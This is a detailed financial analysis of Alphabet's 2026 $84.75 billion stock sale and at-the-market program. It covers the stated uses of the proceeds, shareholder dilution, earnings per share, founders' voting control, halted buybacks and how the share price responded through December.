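The headline of Alphabet's pricing announcement described an $84.75 billion capital raise "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute," but the company's quarterly report gives a different purpose for almost half of that amount.

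| Part of the deal | Size after the banks' options | Stated use | Cash received by September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire's purchase, the public share sale and the preferred stock | $49.95 billion | General corporate purposes, including AI infrastructure | $49.5 billion |
| At-the-market program | Up to $40 billion | Mainly taxes on employee stock awards | About $12.4 billion |

The word "raised" was also premature, and Google more carefully called $85 billion an "expected total" in its note on the investor presentation.

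Alphabet can spend even the $49.95 billion on things other than AI, because "general corporate purposes" is standard wording that allows almost any use. It used about $1 billion for the capped calls and could use the rest to buy another company or repay debt without breaking any promise to the buyers.

Money is fungible, however, so if Alphabet pays $22 billion of taxes a year by selling stock, it has $22 billion more of its own cash for data centers.

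That reply is correct, but the same reasoning could justify saying that Alphabet sold the stock to fund almost anything, such as its dividends or its purchase of Wiz.

Alphabet used to cover payments connected with employees' stock awards easily, but it now needed outside money for them. In the first half of 2025, it had $24 billion of operating cash flow left after capital expenditure, more than four times what it spent on those payments. In the first half of 2026, it had $4.3 billion left, about a third of what the payments cost. The amount left fell because capital expenditure grew by $41 billion while operating cash flow grew by $21 billion.

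AI spending therefore explains much, but not all, of the need for the program, even though Alphabet plans to use the proceeds mainly for taxes. Higher taxes on stock awards also contributed, as did Alphabet's acquisitions, without which it could have paid those taxes several times over from its own cash. Some of the taxes are arguably an AI cost too, since the employees receiving stock include the people who build Alphabet's models, but the company does not say how many of the shares go to them.

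In the June deal, Alphabet sold about $50 billion of stock, largely because of AI spending, and arranged to sell up to $40 billion more, mainly to cover employees' taxes. The description "$85 billion for AI" is defensible as an account of Alphabet's motives, but it is wrong about how much the company had raised and how it planned to use the money.

### What Alphabet has sold so far

The $12.4 billion of third-quarter stock sales that Rijo reported probably came from this program, because all the buyers in the June sales had already paid. If so, about $27.6 billion of the $40 billion limit remained at the end of September. That figure would be lower if Alphabet had also agreed to forward sales that it had not yet settled.

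At about $350 a share, close to the stock's price in mid-August, $12.4 billion equals about 35 million shares. The count would be about 38 million at an average price of $330 and about 34 million at $370. The commission would have been at most about $62 million.

The third quarter had 49 trading days after Alphabet announced its second-quarter earnings. If Alphabet sold shares on all of them, it sold an average of about $250 million a day, or roughly 720,000 shares. That is around 1.4% of the daily trading volume in October. If it stopped in mid-September, ahead of its next results, the average would have been closer to 2% of that volume. Most traders would not have noticed sales of either size.

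The $12.4 billion is a large amount for a program meant mainly for taxes. It is more than twice Alphabet's taxes on stock awards in the first half, which averaged $5.4 billion a quarter. Alphabet may have been replacing cash it had spent on taxes earlier in the year. With a typical third quarter, its taxes for the first nine months would total about $16 billion, more than the stock sales raised. It may also have been raising money early for future taxes, or using some of it for other spending.

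Rijo presents the quarter's stock and bond sales as a way of paying for AI spending. The stock sales alone would have covered the negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. But free cash flow does not include taxes on stock awards, because Alphabet lists them under financing activities. If those taxes were again about $5.4 billion, the shortfall and the taxes together came to $14.5 billion, slightly more than the stock sales raised.

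Alphabet did well to sell when it did. Class A shares closed at $283.82 on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). At that price, the same 35 million shares would have raised about $10 billion instead of $12.4 billion. An investor who paid $350 a share had lost 19% by then.

At the lower price, selling the rest of the program would dilute existing shareholders more. The remaining $27.6 billion would take about 97 million shares at $283.82, compared with 79 million at $350. Alphabet can wait for a better price, since it sets the minimum each day and held plenty of cash and securities at the end of June. But if it waits, it would again have to pay the taxes from its own cash, just as it plans to increase capital expenditure further in the fourth quarter.

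Alphabet's next quarterly figures, probably due in early February 2027, should show whether it kept selling after the fall.

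## How much existing shareholders were diluted

Alphabet's June 2026 deal will add about 2% to its share count if the company sells the whole $40 billion program and the preferred stock converts on schedule. The shares it issued in June added 0.72%. The rest depends on how much stock Alphabet sells through the program, the prices it gets, and its share price in 2029.

### Counting the new shares

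On March 31, 2026, Alphabet had 12,116 million shares: 5,824 million Class A, 836 million Class B and 5,456 million Class C. The table adds each part of the deal to that total, assuming Alphabet splits the program evenly between Class A and Class C and sells at the June 2 closing prices.

| Part of the deal | New shares (millions) | Increase over the March count | Running total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
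| Public sale | 58.6 | 0.48% | 12,175 |
| Berkshire's purchase | 28.6 | 0.24% | 12,203 |
| Preferred stock, on conversion | 43.6–54.5 | 0.36–0.45% | 12,247–12,258 |
| $40 billion program, if fully sold | 111.1 | 0.92% | 12,358–12,369 |
| **Total** | **242–253** | **2.0–2.1%** | |

An existing holder's stake shrinks by slightly less, 1.96–2.04%.

Someone with 1,000 shares owned one part in 12.12 million of Alphabet in March and one part in 12.20 million after the June sales. After the full deal, the stake would be about one part in 12.36 million, the same as 980 shares in March. To keep the March percentage, this shareholder would have to buy 7 more shares after the June sales, or 20 or 21 in total after the full deal.

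About a tenth of the total comes from enlarging the deal after the announcement. The bigger public offerings and the banks' options added 16 million ordinary shares and another 10–12 million on conversion of the preferred stock, together a little over 0.2% of the March share count.

Two smaller items could change the total. The capped calls would reduce it by at most about 7.3 million shares. Alphabet may also pay the preferred dividends in stock. It paid the first one in cash, but paying the ten due from February 2027 onward in stock would add about 11 million shares, or 0.1%, at a share price of $274.

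The prospectus for the public sale appears to misstate the total share count. Alphabet listed 5,849 million Class A, 836 million Class B and 5,481 million Class C shares outstanding after the sale, before the banks' option. These add up to 12,166 million, but the prospectus gives the total as 12,284 million. The class figures are almost certainly right, since they equal the March count plus the shares on offer. Comparing the stated total with the March count would suggest that the sale added 1.4%, more than three times the true 0.42%.

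### At a lower stock price

The program is the only large part of the deal with no upper limit on its share count, because Alphabet fixed its size in dollars. According to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026), a German market report, on December 1 the stock was about 15% above its November low of $238.05, which implies a price of about $274.

Alphabet had probably sold about 35 million shares for $12.4 billion by the end of September, leaving $27.6 billion still to sell. The next table shows how much selling the rest would dilute shareholders at different share prices. It assumes that the preferred stock converts into the maximum number of common shares, which will happen if the common stock is still below the initial prices in 2029.

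| Price for the remaining $27.6 billion | Shares still to sell (millions) | New shares from the whole deal (millions) | Increase over the March count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $360, the June 2 average of both classes | 77 | 254 | 2.1% |
| $274, early December | 101 | 278 | 2.3% |
| $238, the November low | 116 | 293 | 2.4% |

The fall in the stock has therefore made the deal only slightly more dilutive. The price would have to drop to about $148 for total dilution to reach 3%. The higher figures assume that Alphabet keeps selling shares regardless of price.

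Alphabet did give buyers a reason to expect heavy use of the program. In June it said it expected to put about $30 billion of the proceeds toward employees' taxes for 2026 alone. Its accounts point to a smaller tax bill, but the statement suggests that management expected to use the program within a year or so and saw the 0.92% in the first table as more than a remote possibility.

### How much value changed hands

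If a company has N shares worth P each and sells n new ones at a lower price p, each existing share loses

n × (P − p) / (N + n)

The public sale sold 58.6 million shares at an average discount of $6.62 to the June 2 close. Existing shareholders lost about $390 million in total, or 3.2 cents a share.

Berkshire's shares cost $289 million less than they were worth at the same closing prices, which adds 2.4 cents per share. Bank fees on the ordinary and preferred shares came to $388 million, or another 3.2 cents per share, although that money went to the banks, not the new shareholders. The preferred stock had no market price before the sale, so there is no comparable discount to measure.

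Altogether this comes to about 9 cents a share. The holder of 1,000 shares lost about $87 on an investment worth $360,000.

Berkshire's discount would cost existing shareholders about 6 cents a share, instead of 2.4 cents, if measured from the price before the announcement, though part of that compensated Berkshire for committing before the news was public.

The figures above assume that the market price was the true value of the shares. Management may have known better, or investors may have been too optimistic, and such mispricing could easily outweigh the discounts. Suppose Alphabet was really worth 20% more than its price on June 2. Selling 87 million shares at an average of $352 would have cost existing holders about $7 billion, or 57 cents a share. That is only 0.13% of what their shares were worth, because the company sold few new shares relative to the number outstanding.

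At a share price of $274, the investors who bought ordinary shares in June have so far lost about $6.8 billion, and existing shareholders are about 56 cents a share better off than if Alphabet had not sold those shares. That gain is small compared with the fall of more than $80 in the share price, and it could reverse if the stock recovers.

### Earnings per share

A deal like this lowers earnings per share because Alphabet must subtract the preferred dividends from its profit and divide the rest among more shares.

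The third quarter of 2026 was the first full quarter with both effects. Alphabet earned $26.47 billion, of which $26.17 billion was available to ordinary shareholders, and reported diluted earnings of $2.12 a share, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The $0.30 billion difference is one quarter's preferred dividend. Some press accounts, including *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026), give $26.17 billion as Alphabet's net income.

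Dividing Alphabet's third-quarter earnings of $26.17 billion by its earnings per share of $2.12 gives about 12.34 billion shares, which probably leaves out the preferred stock. Under accounting rules, a company treats convertible stock as already converted only if doing so lowers earnings per share. It did in the second quarter, when the dividend came to about $5.40 for each share the preferred stock would have become and Alphabet earned $9.23 a share before dilution because of huge investment gains. In the third quarter, the dividend came to $5.52 for each such share, compared with the $2.12 Alphabet earned. Treating the preferred stock as converted would have raised earnings per share, so Alphabet had to subtract the dividend from earnings instead.

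Third-quarter earnings would have been about $2.16 a share, 4 cents more, without the June deal and the program, if nothing else had changed. The preferred dividends account for 2.4 cents of that difference, the ordinary shares sold in June for 1.5 cents and the program for perhaps 0.2 cents. The program's effect was small because Alphabet sold those shares during the quarter, and the calculation uses the average number of shares outstanding. Those shares will count in full from the fourth quarter.

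Without the June sales, Alphabet would not have had the $48.5 billion it kept from them. If that money earned 4% a year, it added about 3 cents a share after tax, so the net cost was about a cent a share. A 4% return is too high an estimate for some of the cash, because money spent on a half-built data center earns nothing yet.

Borrowing $50 billion at 5% interest would have reduced third-quarter earnings by about 4 cents a share after tax, almost exactly as much as the June sales did. If profits doubled, the June sales would cost about 5.5 cents a share each quarter, while the interest would still cost about 4 cents.

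The third quarter was poor mainly because Alphabet's investments lost value. Huamani reports that these losses reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, about 13 times the effect of the stock sales. The losses also explain most of the drop in earnings per share from $2.87 a year earlier. Net income fell by 24%. Preferred dividends brought the decline to 25% for ordinary shareholders' income, and a larger share count, which includes stock that went to employees, brought it to 26% for earnings per share.

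Earnings per share may rise slightly when the preferred stock converts in 2029. Alphabet will stop paying $1.2 billion a year in dividends but will have 43.6–54.5 million more shares. If it is earning about $22 a share or less annually by then, the dividend saving will outweigh the effect of the extra shares.

### Votes and the founders' control

Voting power was diluted less than ownership because about half of the new shares have no votes. The June sales added 43.5 million Class A shares to a company with about 14.2 billion votes, so an existing Class A holder's share of the votes shrank by 0.3%, while their ownership shrank by 0.7%. The full deal would reduce their share of the votes by about 0.9% and their ownership by 2%.

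Class B shares had 58.94% of the votes before the deal. Alphabet calculated their voting power at 58.83% after the public sale, excluding the banks' option and Berkshire's purchase. Including both lowers it to about 58.76%.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52.7% of the votes in April through their Class B stock. If they keep that stock, they will have about 52.2% after the full deal, assuming Alphabet splits the $40 billion program evenly between Class A and Class C shares at June prices. Even if Alphabet sold all $40 billion as Class A stock at $274 a share, they would keep nearly 52%. Starting from the July share count, Alphabet would have to issue about 710 million more Class A shares to end their majority, and at $274 each those shares would sell for more than $190 billion.

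The founders' own share sales are a greater threat to their control than dilution. A Class B share carries ten votes, but when its owner sells it, it becomes a Class A share with one vote. Page and Brin would lose their voting majority if they sold about 65 million of their nearly 750 million Class B shares. Between October 2024 and July 2026, the number of Class B shares fell from 864 million to 835 million, and Class B's voting power fell from 59.7% to 58.7%. The June deal explains less than a fifth of that drop in voting power.

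Class A shareholders have therefore lost very little influence, mostly because they had little before the deal. The founders could already outvote them and still can.

### Reported share counts

Alphabet's actual share count also reflects stock given to employees and, until recently, buybacks.

| Date | Shares outstanding (millions) |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | 12,241 |
| June 30, 2025 | 12,104 |
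| October 22, 2025 | 12,067 |
| January 28, 2026 | 12,097 |
| March 31, 2026 | 12,116 |
| June 30, 2026 | 12,230 |
| September 30, 2026 (estimate) | about 12,290 |

Alphabet's share count rose by 114 million in the second quarter. The June sales added 87 million shares, and employee stock made up nearly all of the other 27 million. The September estimate adds about 35 million shares from the program and another typical quarter of employee stock. It is consistent with the 12.34 billion shares implied by third-quarter earnings, a figure that includes part of employees' unvested stock.

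Buybacks reduced Alphabet's share count in the year to October 2025, but the June sales and nine months of stock issued to employees reversed almost all of that reduction. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet probably had more shares than it did two years earlier.

Alphabet also dilutes shareholders every year by issuing stock to employees. It issued them 57 million shares in the first half of 2025 and about 54 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace it issues nearly 110 million a year, or 0.9% of the company, which is more than it sold in June. At the end of March, employees also held unvested awards covering 321 million Class C shares, or 2.6% of the company, which is more than the whole June deal would add.

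The yearly figure excludes the shares Alphabet withholds for taxes. If Alphabet sells enough new stock through the program to pay all of those taxes, the yearly increase rises to about 170 million shares, or 1.4%. The program and employee stock are therefore related sources of dilution.

### Have the buybacks stopped?

Alphabet has in practice stopped buying back shares, although it has not cancelled its buyback program. It bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Its $70 billion buyback authorization from April 2025 was almost entirely unused at the end of June 2026 and has no expiry date.

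Alphabet's share count had been falling, but it began to rise before the June sale, growing by 21 million between October 22 and the end of 2025. Stock issued to employees would alone normally add about that many shares, so Alphabet must have slowed its buybacks sharply by then. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows the count still rising in January.

The missing buybacks matter about as much to existing shareholders as the June sale. The $28.3 billion Alphabet spent on buybacks in the first half of 2025 would have bought about 83 million shares a year later at $340 each, almost as many as it sold in June.

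### Is 2% a small change or the start of a larger one?

A 2% dilution is small compared with most other things that affect Alphabet shareholders. The stock fell six times as much on October 29. Xinhua reported that operating income rose 30% in the year to the third quarter. The diluted share count grew about 1.3% over the same period, so operating income per share still grew about 28%. In return for the dilution, the June sales brought in about $4 of cash for every Alphabet share.

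Alphabet's timing was also good. In the first half of 2025 it paid about $28.6 billion, including tax, for 164 million shares, or $174 each. In June 2026 it sold 87 million shares for $30.7 billion, or $352 each. Together, the buybacks and the sale left it with $2 billion more cash and 77 million fewer shares. Buying stock at a low price and selling it at a high one helps the shareholders who stay, even if the sale dilutes them.

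The counterargument is that Alphabet's share count may now grow instead of shrink. In the year to October 2025, buybacks reduced the count by 1.4%, even after counting stock issued to employees, so a shareholder who neither bought nor sold ended up owning slightly more of the company. If Alphabet stops buying back shares and sells enough stock to cover employees' taxes, the count will grow by about 1.4% a year. After five years, the same shareholder would own about 13% less of the company than if buybacks had continued at the earlier pace.

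That comparison leaves out the many tens of billions of dollars a year that the buybacks would have cost. Alphabet can spend that money on data centers instead, so shareholders lose by holding a smaller stake only if the data centers earn too little.

Alphabet's wording suggests that the program is temporary. Its June prospectus describes the program as supporting a change in how the company pays employees' taxes "for a period of time." Google's published funding plan lists operating cash flow, debt and "today's equity offering," but it neither commits the company to regular stock sales nor rules them out.

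Alphabet is unlikely to resume large buybacks soon, whether or not it sells more stock, because its spending obligations are growing so fast. Ashkenazi said in October that capital expenditure would still "increase significantly" in 2027, according to Huamani. Rijo reports that at the end of September Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started, up from $85.2 billion, mostly for data centers, in June. Its guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment had nearly doubled, to $98.5 billion.

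The 2% is therefore a poor guide to future dilution. Shareholders have good reason to expect the share count to keep rising through 2027, mostly because Alphabet is issuing stock to employees and not buying back shares, but much less reason to expect another sale as large as June's. At the third quarter's pace, Alphabet would use up the program around April 2027. If it then sets up another, the first will be much harder to describe as temporary.

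## How the stock price responded

Alphabet's Class A stock fell 3.9% on June 2, 2026, the first trading day after the company announced the share sale, while the wider market barely moved. The fall cut Alphabet's market value by about $175 billion. Two days later the stock had recovered almost all of that loss relative to the market. It has since fallen much further, but mostly after Alphabet's third-quarter results in October and during a sell-off in AI shares in November.

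### The week of the sale

Bloomberg published *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) at 5:13 p.m. New York time on Monday, June 1, about an hour after the stock market closed, so Tuesday was the first full day investors could react.

| Date | Class A close | Change since June 1 | Market's change since June 1 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, May 29 | $380.34 | | | |
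| Monday, June 1 | $376.37 | | | |
| Tuesday, June 2 | $361.85 | −3.9% | +0.03% | −3.9 |
| Thursday, June 4 | $372.18 | −1.1% | −0.9% | −0.2 |
| Friday, June 5 | $368.53 | −2.1% | −5.7% | +3.6 |

The first two closing prices come from MarketBeat's *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Price Down 1%* and the last from StatMuse (2026), a data site. The June 4 price is calculated from the 0.98% fall Barchart listed for June 5.

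Through June 4, the table uses the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all Nasdaq-listed stocks, to represent the market. The index levels come from ABC News' *Wall Street inches to more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026) and Dow Jones' *NASDAQ Composite Falls 0.09% to 26830.96* (2026). The June 5 row adds that day's 4.8% fall in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies, from FRED's *Close Settle* (2026).

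Most of the June 2 fall happened before the market opened. *Alphabet Stock Slides on $80 Billion AI Funding Plan* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026) gave a premarket price of $362.54, which it described as a 2.7% fall. That percentage fits Class C shares better than Class A, which would have been down 3.7% at that price, but in either case most of the day's decline had already happened.

The stock may have slipped further on Wednesday. Around noon, Rautmare (2026) reported in *Google Owner Alphabet Prices Upsized $84.75B Capital Raise* that both classes were up nearly 13% for the year, which would put Class A at about $353, just under the $355.20 public offering price set the evening before. A stock often moves toward the offering price at that stage, because investors who can buy new shares at that price have little reason to pay more for existing ones.

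By Thursday's close, when Alphabet delivered the new shares, public investors had a paper gain of nearly 5%, or about $1 billion across both classes. Alphabet could have sold the stock for more by waiting two days, but it had no way to know that on Tuesday evening.

Alphabet and Berkshire probably set their price at a discount to the May 29 close of $380.34. Dividing Berkshire's $5 billion by the number of Class A shares it bought gives $351.8145 a share, exactly 7.5% below that close. The average of $350 across the two classes therefore looks like a coincidence rather than a round number that the two sides chose. The 6.5% discount that Greg Abel cited in September was measured from Monday's lower close.

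### How much value Alphabet lost

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement by subtracting the market's return from the stock's return. This market-adjusted return is meant to leave only the part of the move that belongs to the company. For Alphabet on June 2 it was

−3.86% − 0.03% = −3.89%

MarketBeat put the company's value at $4.56 trillion the day before, so the loss comes to about $175 billion.

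This slightly understates Alphabet's fall compared with other companies, because Alphabet makes up roughly a tenth of the Nasdaq Composite and pulled it down. Without Alphabet, the index would have risen about 0.4%. Relative to the rest of the index, Alphabet fell 4.3%, or about $195 billion.

The lower figure is still more than twice the $80 billion Alphabet had announced and three and a half times the cash it received in June. Dilution accounts for less than 1% of the fall, since the discounts and bank fees in the June sales cost existing shareholders about $1 billion.

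If Alphabet sold $80 billion of stock at the June 1 price and wasted all the proceeds, new shareholders would bear a little of the loss and existing shareholders would lose about $79 billion. Existing shareholders actually lost more than twice that much on June 2. So even if investors expected Alphabet to waste all the money, at least some of the fall must have had another cause, such as lower expectations for the rest of Alphabet's business or a temporary lack of buyers at the old price.

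### Why stocks fall when companies sell shares

The best-known explanation of why stocks tend to fall when companies announce share sales comes from Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf, in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). Suppose a stock trades at $100 and is worth either $120 or $80. Its managers know which, but investors consider the two equally likely. If the stock is worth $120, selling new shares at $100 gives the buyers $20 a share at the expense of existing shareholders, so managers who look after those shareholders will prefer to borrow or wait. If the stock is worth $80, selling at $100 benefits existing shareholders. Investors understand this, so when the company announces a sale, they lower their estimate toward $80.

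The price need not fall by the full amount of the suspected overpricing, because some companies have to sell stock whatever it is worth. This reason applied less to Alphabet, which could easily have borrowed the money. Its timing also looked suspicious. Schaeffer's Investment Research noted that the stock had more than doubled in twelve months and had reached a record of $408.61 on May 18, two weeks before the announcement.

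A little suspicion among investors would have been enough to produce the fall. If they came to believe there was a one-in-five chance that the managers knew the stock was 20% too expensive, the price should drop by 4%.

The capped calls and the preferred stock suggest the opposite, though, because both work out better for Alphabet than a plain sale of ordinary shares only if the stock rises strongly. Berkshire, an experienced buyer, had also agreed to buy $10 billion of stock, although its 7.5% discount gave it some protection.

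The extra supply of shares is another reason the price might fall, because investors who already own as much Alphabet stock as they want will buy more only at a lower price. The public offering included 29.3 million Class A shares, almost as many as the 31.4 million that trade on an average day, according to MarketBeat. Funds that planned to hedge the preferred stock also had ordinary shares to sell, and the $40 billion program was set to add more supply later. In a market as large as Alphabet's, this pressure should mostly fade once investors have absorbed the new shares.

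Investors may also have had doubts about how Alphabet would spend the money. ABC News linked the stock's fall to worries about a bubble in AI investment, noting that Alphabet's planned $190 billion of spending in 2026 was more than Disney's market value. When a company sells stock to pay for its investments, it signals that its own cash may not be enough, and investors may then scrutinize all of its spending, including the part it could already afford.

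Other AI stocks rose the same day, June 2. Marvell Technology, which designs chips for data centers, gained 32.5%, Hewlett Packard Enterprise gained 19.5%, and Generac gained 5.7% on an order for backup generators. These companies had good news of their own, so their gains don't prove much about Alphabet, but they do show that investors weren't abandoning AI. If investors were worried about spending, they were worried about the companies that pay for data centers rather than their suppliers.

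The quick recovery fits the supply explanation best. Investors who had learned that managers considered the stock overpriced, or who doubted Alphabet's spending, would have had no reason to change their minds by Thursday, whereas temporary selling pressure should have ended around then. The news that Alphabet had enlarged the offerings may also have helped by showing strong demand. But many other things can move a stock's price over two days, so the recovery does not rule out a lasting loss of a percent or two.

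The comparison with June 5 is even less certain. Alphabet fell only 1% that day, while the Nasdaq-100 fell almost 5%, and nothing about the share sale obviously explains the difference. Alphabet may have been less exposed to whatever investors were selling.

### Was the fall unusual?

A company's stock price normally falls about 3% when it announces an equity offering. In *Seasoned Equity Offerings* (1986), Ronald Masulis and Ashok Korwar found an average fall of 3.25% for 388 offerings that US-listed industrial companies announced between 1963 and 1980. Paul Asquith and David Mullins found a similar average for 1963 to 1981 in *Equity Issues and Offering Dilution* (1986).

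These studies measured returns over two days, partly because newspapers often reported an announcement the day after it was made. Over two days, Alphabet's stock fell 4.9%, including a 1% loss on June 1, when the Nasdaq Composite and S&P 500 reached record closes, as Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Nasdaq, S&P 500 Start June With 5th-Straight Record Close* (2026) reported. The June 1 fall probably had nothing to do with the sale. Leaked news of an $80 billion stock sale would normally cause heavy trading, but MarketBeat reported that the day's volume was 23% below average.

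So Alphabet's 3.9% was a little worse than the historical average. It was far worse for the size of the sale.

Asquith and Mullins calculated that industrial companies lost market value equal to 31% of the money they planned to raise. At that rate, Alphabet would have lost about $25 billion, or 0.5% of its market value. It lost about 220% of the planned amount, seven times the historical rate. Asquith and Mullins also found that larger sales tended to cause larger falls, but Alphabet's sale was worth less than 2% of its market value, while companies in the old studies typically sold stock worth around a tenth of theirs.

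Two things limit what this comparison shows. If investors treat a share sale mainly as news about what managers believe, the size of the sale may matter less than the decision to sell, and the loss would look enormous relative to the proceeds at any very large company. Alphabet had also been buying back its own stock a year earlier, so its sale was probably a bigger surprise than one by a company that sells stock regularly.

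One day's price change is also an imprecise measure of the announcement's effect. If Alphabet's stock typically moves about 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, the effect could plausibly have been anywhere from −1% to −7%. This kind of noise cancels out in averages over hundreds of companies, but not in the result for a single company. The June 2 fall is large enough that the announcement almost certainly caused some of it, but the data do not show that investors reacted seven times as severely as usual.

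### What analysts and investors said

Wall Street analysts were already very positive about Alphabet, and there was little sign that the sale changed that. On June 1, MarketBeat counted 49 analysts who recommended buying the stock, five who recommended holding it and none who recommended selling. Their average price target, usually a forecast for the next year, was $413.33.

According to MarketBeat (2026), Wells Fargo repeated its $435 price target and "overweight" rating on June 2. An overweight rating is a recommendation to own more of a stock than usual. Wells Fargo was also one of the banks selling the new shares, so its favorable report deserves less weight than an outsider's, even though US rules are supposed to keep a bank's analysts independent of the bankers who work on such deals.

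Small investors seemed to agree with the analysts. Rautmare described sentiment on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, as "bullish" on June 3, with a high volume of messages. People who post about a stock often own it already, so their sentiment is weak evidence of what the wider public thought.

The doubts that week were more about AI spending in general than about the terms of Alphabet's deal, such as the discount and the preferred dividend. Critics mentioned by ABC News questioned whether AI would produce enough profit to justify the investment, and Warren Buffett raised the same concern to CNBC in July. Bulls and skeptics mostly disagreed about how much Alphabet's data centers would earn, and the sale gave them no new information about that.

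### The price from June to December

Alphabet's stock stayed close to or above the offering price for most of June and fell below it over the summer.

| Date | Price | Compared with the offering price |
|---|---|---|
| June 16 close | $373.25 | 5% higher |
| June 30, both classes | about $357 | 1% higher |
| Mid-August, both classes | about $345 | 2% lower |
| Mid-September | $342.36 | 4% lower |
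| October 19 | $344.18 | 3% lower |
| October 28 close | about $325 | 9% lower |
| October 28, after hours | $295.20 | 17% lower |
| October 29 close | $283.82 | 20% lower |
| November low | $238.05 | 33% lower |
| December 1 | about $274 | 23% lower |

Prices are for Class A unless otherwise noted, but the German reports used for the last two rows do not distinguish between the classes. Rows that cover both classes use the average offering price of $353.50. The June 16 close comes from MarketBeat (2026).

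The stock lost most of its remaining gain in the second half of June. Class C was down 5.1% in trading on June 22, and the next day the Nasdaq fell 1.7%. In *Chip stocks plunge, but bargain-hunters stem losses in other tech names*, Chauhan attributed that day's selling to concerns about interest rates, doubts about AI spending and investors taking money out of technology stocks. Chip stocks fell the most, with an index of them down 7.5%.

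In late July, Alphabet reported second-quarter results, with 82% growth at Google Cloud, and raised its spending plan. The stock fell about 3% from the end of June to mid-August, so investors do not seem to have changed their view of the company much. Alphabet probably began selling shares through the at-the-market program in this period, but too slowly to move the price much.

Analysts remained confident in mid-September, when Google listed 24 who recommended buying Alphabet and four who recommended holding it. Their average price target had reached $428.88. The lowest target, $379, was 11% above the market price, but six weeks later the stock had fallen below $300.

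The stock's largest single fall came after the third-quarter results on October 28. Revenue grew 25% to $127.58 billion, only 0.3% less than analysts had expected, according to ABC News' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Earnings were $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected about $3.01. Investment losses, which analysts may not have meant to include in their forecasts, accounted for 55 cents of the difference, leaving 34 cents unexplained.

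The stock fell about 9% within an hour of the market's close. Later that evening it was down more than 10% (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*). By the end of the next day it was down 12.6%, and Alphabet had lost about $500 billion of market value, almost three times as much as it lost when it announced the share sale.

The stock sales contributed almost nothing to the earnings miss. They reduced earnings by at most about 4 cents a share, and analysts had known most of the terms since June, so their forecasts should already have included the extra shares and the preferred dividends. The main concern for investors was that capital expenditure had outgrown operating cash flow and was still rising.

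AI shares fell broadly in November. Alphabet's stock dropped another 16% between its October 29 close and its November low, then recovered part of that loss.

### Did the sale cause the later fall?

An investor who bought Class A stock in the June offering had lost about 23% by the start of December. The price six months after the offering is much weaker evidence of how investors judged it than the price the next day.

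Investors knew the size of the deal on June 1 and nearly all of its terms by the evening of June 2. Investors who thought those terms were bad could have sold immediately and had no obvious reason to wait until October. The later price moves also followed news that came out after June, particularly the weak cash flow.

The other problem is that noise builds up over time. If Alphabet's stock has an annual volatility of about 30%, its six-month returns have a standard deviation of around 21%. Even if the sale had no effect, the stock would then fall by at least 23% in roughly one six-month period out of seven. Subtracting the market's return would remove some of the noise, but a good comparison would also have to account for Alphabet's heavy exposure to AI, which investors suddenly valued much less in November.

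Some evidence suggests that markets are too slow to absorb the bad news in a stock sale. *The New Issues Puzzle* (1995), by Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter, found that US companies that sold additional stock between 1970 and 1990 returned an average of 7% a year over the next five years, compared with 15% for similar-sized companies that had not sold any. *Is the Abnormal Return Following Equity Issuances Anomalous?* (2000), by Alon Brav, Christopher Geczy and Paul Gompers, found that the poor returns were concentrated among small companies whose stock was expensive relative to their accounting value. Alphabet is one of the world's largest companies, so these results are weak evidence that the sale caused its stock's later losses.

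A better argument for a connection is that the share sale and the October fall had a common cause. Alphabet sold stock in June because it expected its spending to outgrow its cash flow, and the stock fell in October after investors saw that it had. On this view, the sale was an early warning and did not itself damage the company, and investors who pushed the stock back up to $372 by June 4 were wrong to ignore the warning.

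I find this fairly convincing as an account of the spending, because Alphabet had told investors in June to expect another large increase in 2027. It is less convincing as evidence that management knew the stock was overpriced. Part of the weak cash flow came from inventory and other working capital, and the investment losses depended on market prices that Alphabet could not predict. The company was also still selling stock in the third quarter, probably at around $350 a share. That is consistent with managers thinking the price was too high, but also with their following the plan they had announced in June.
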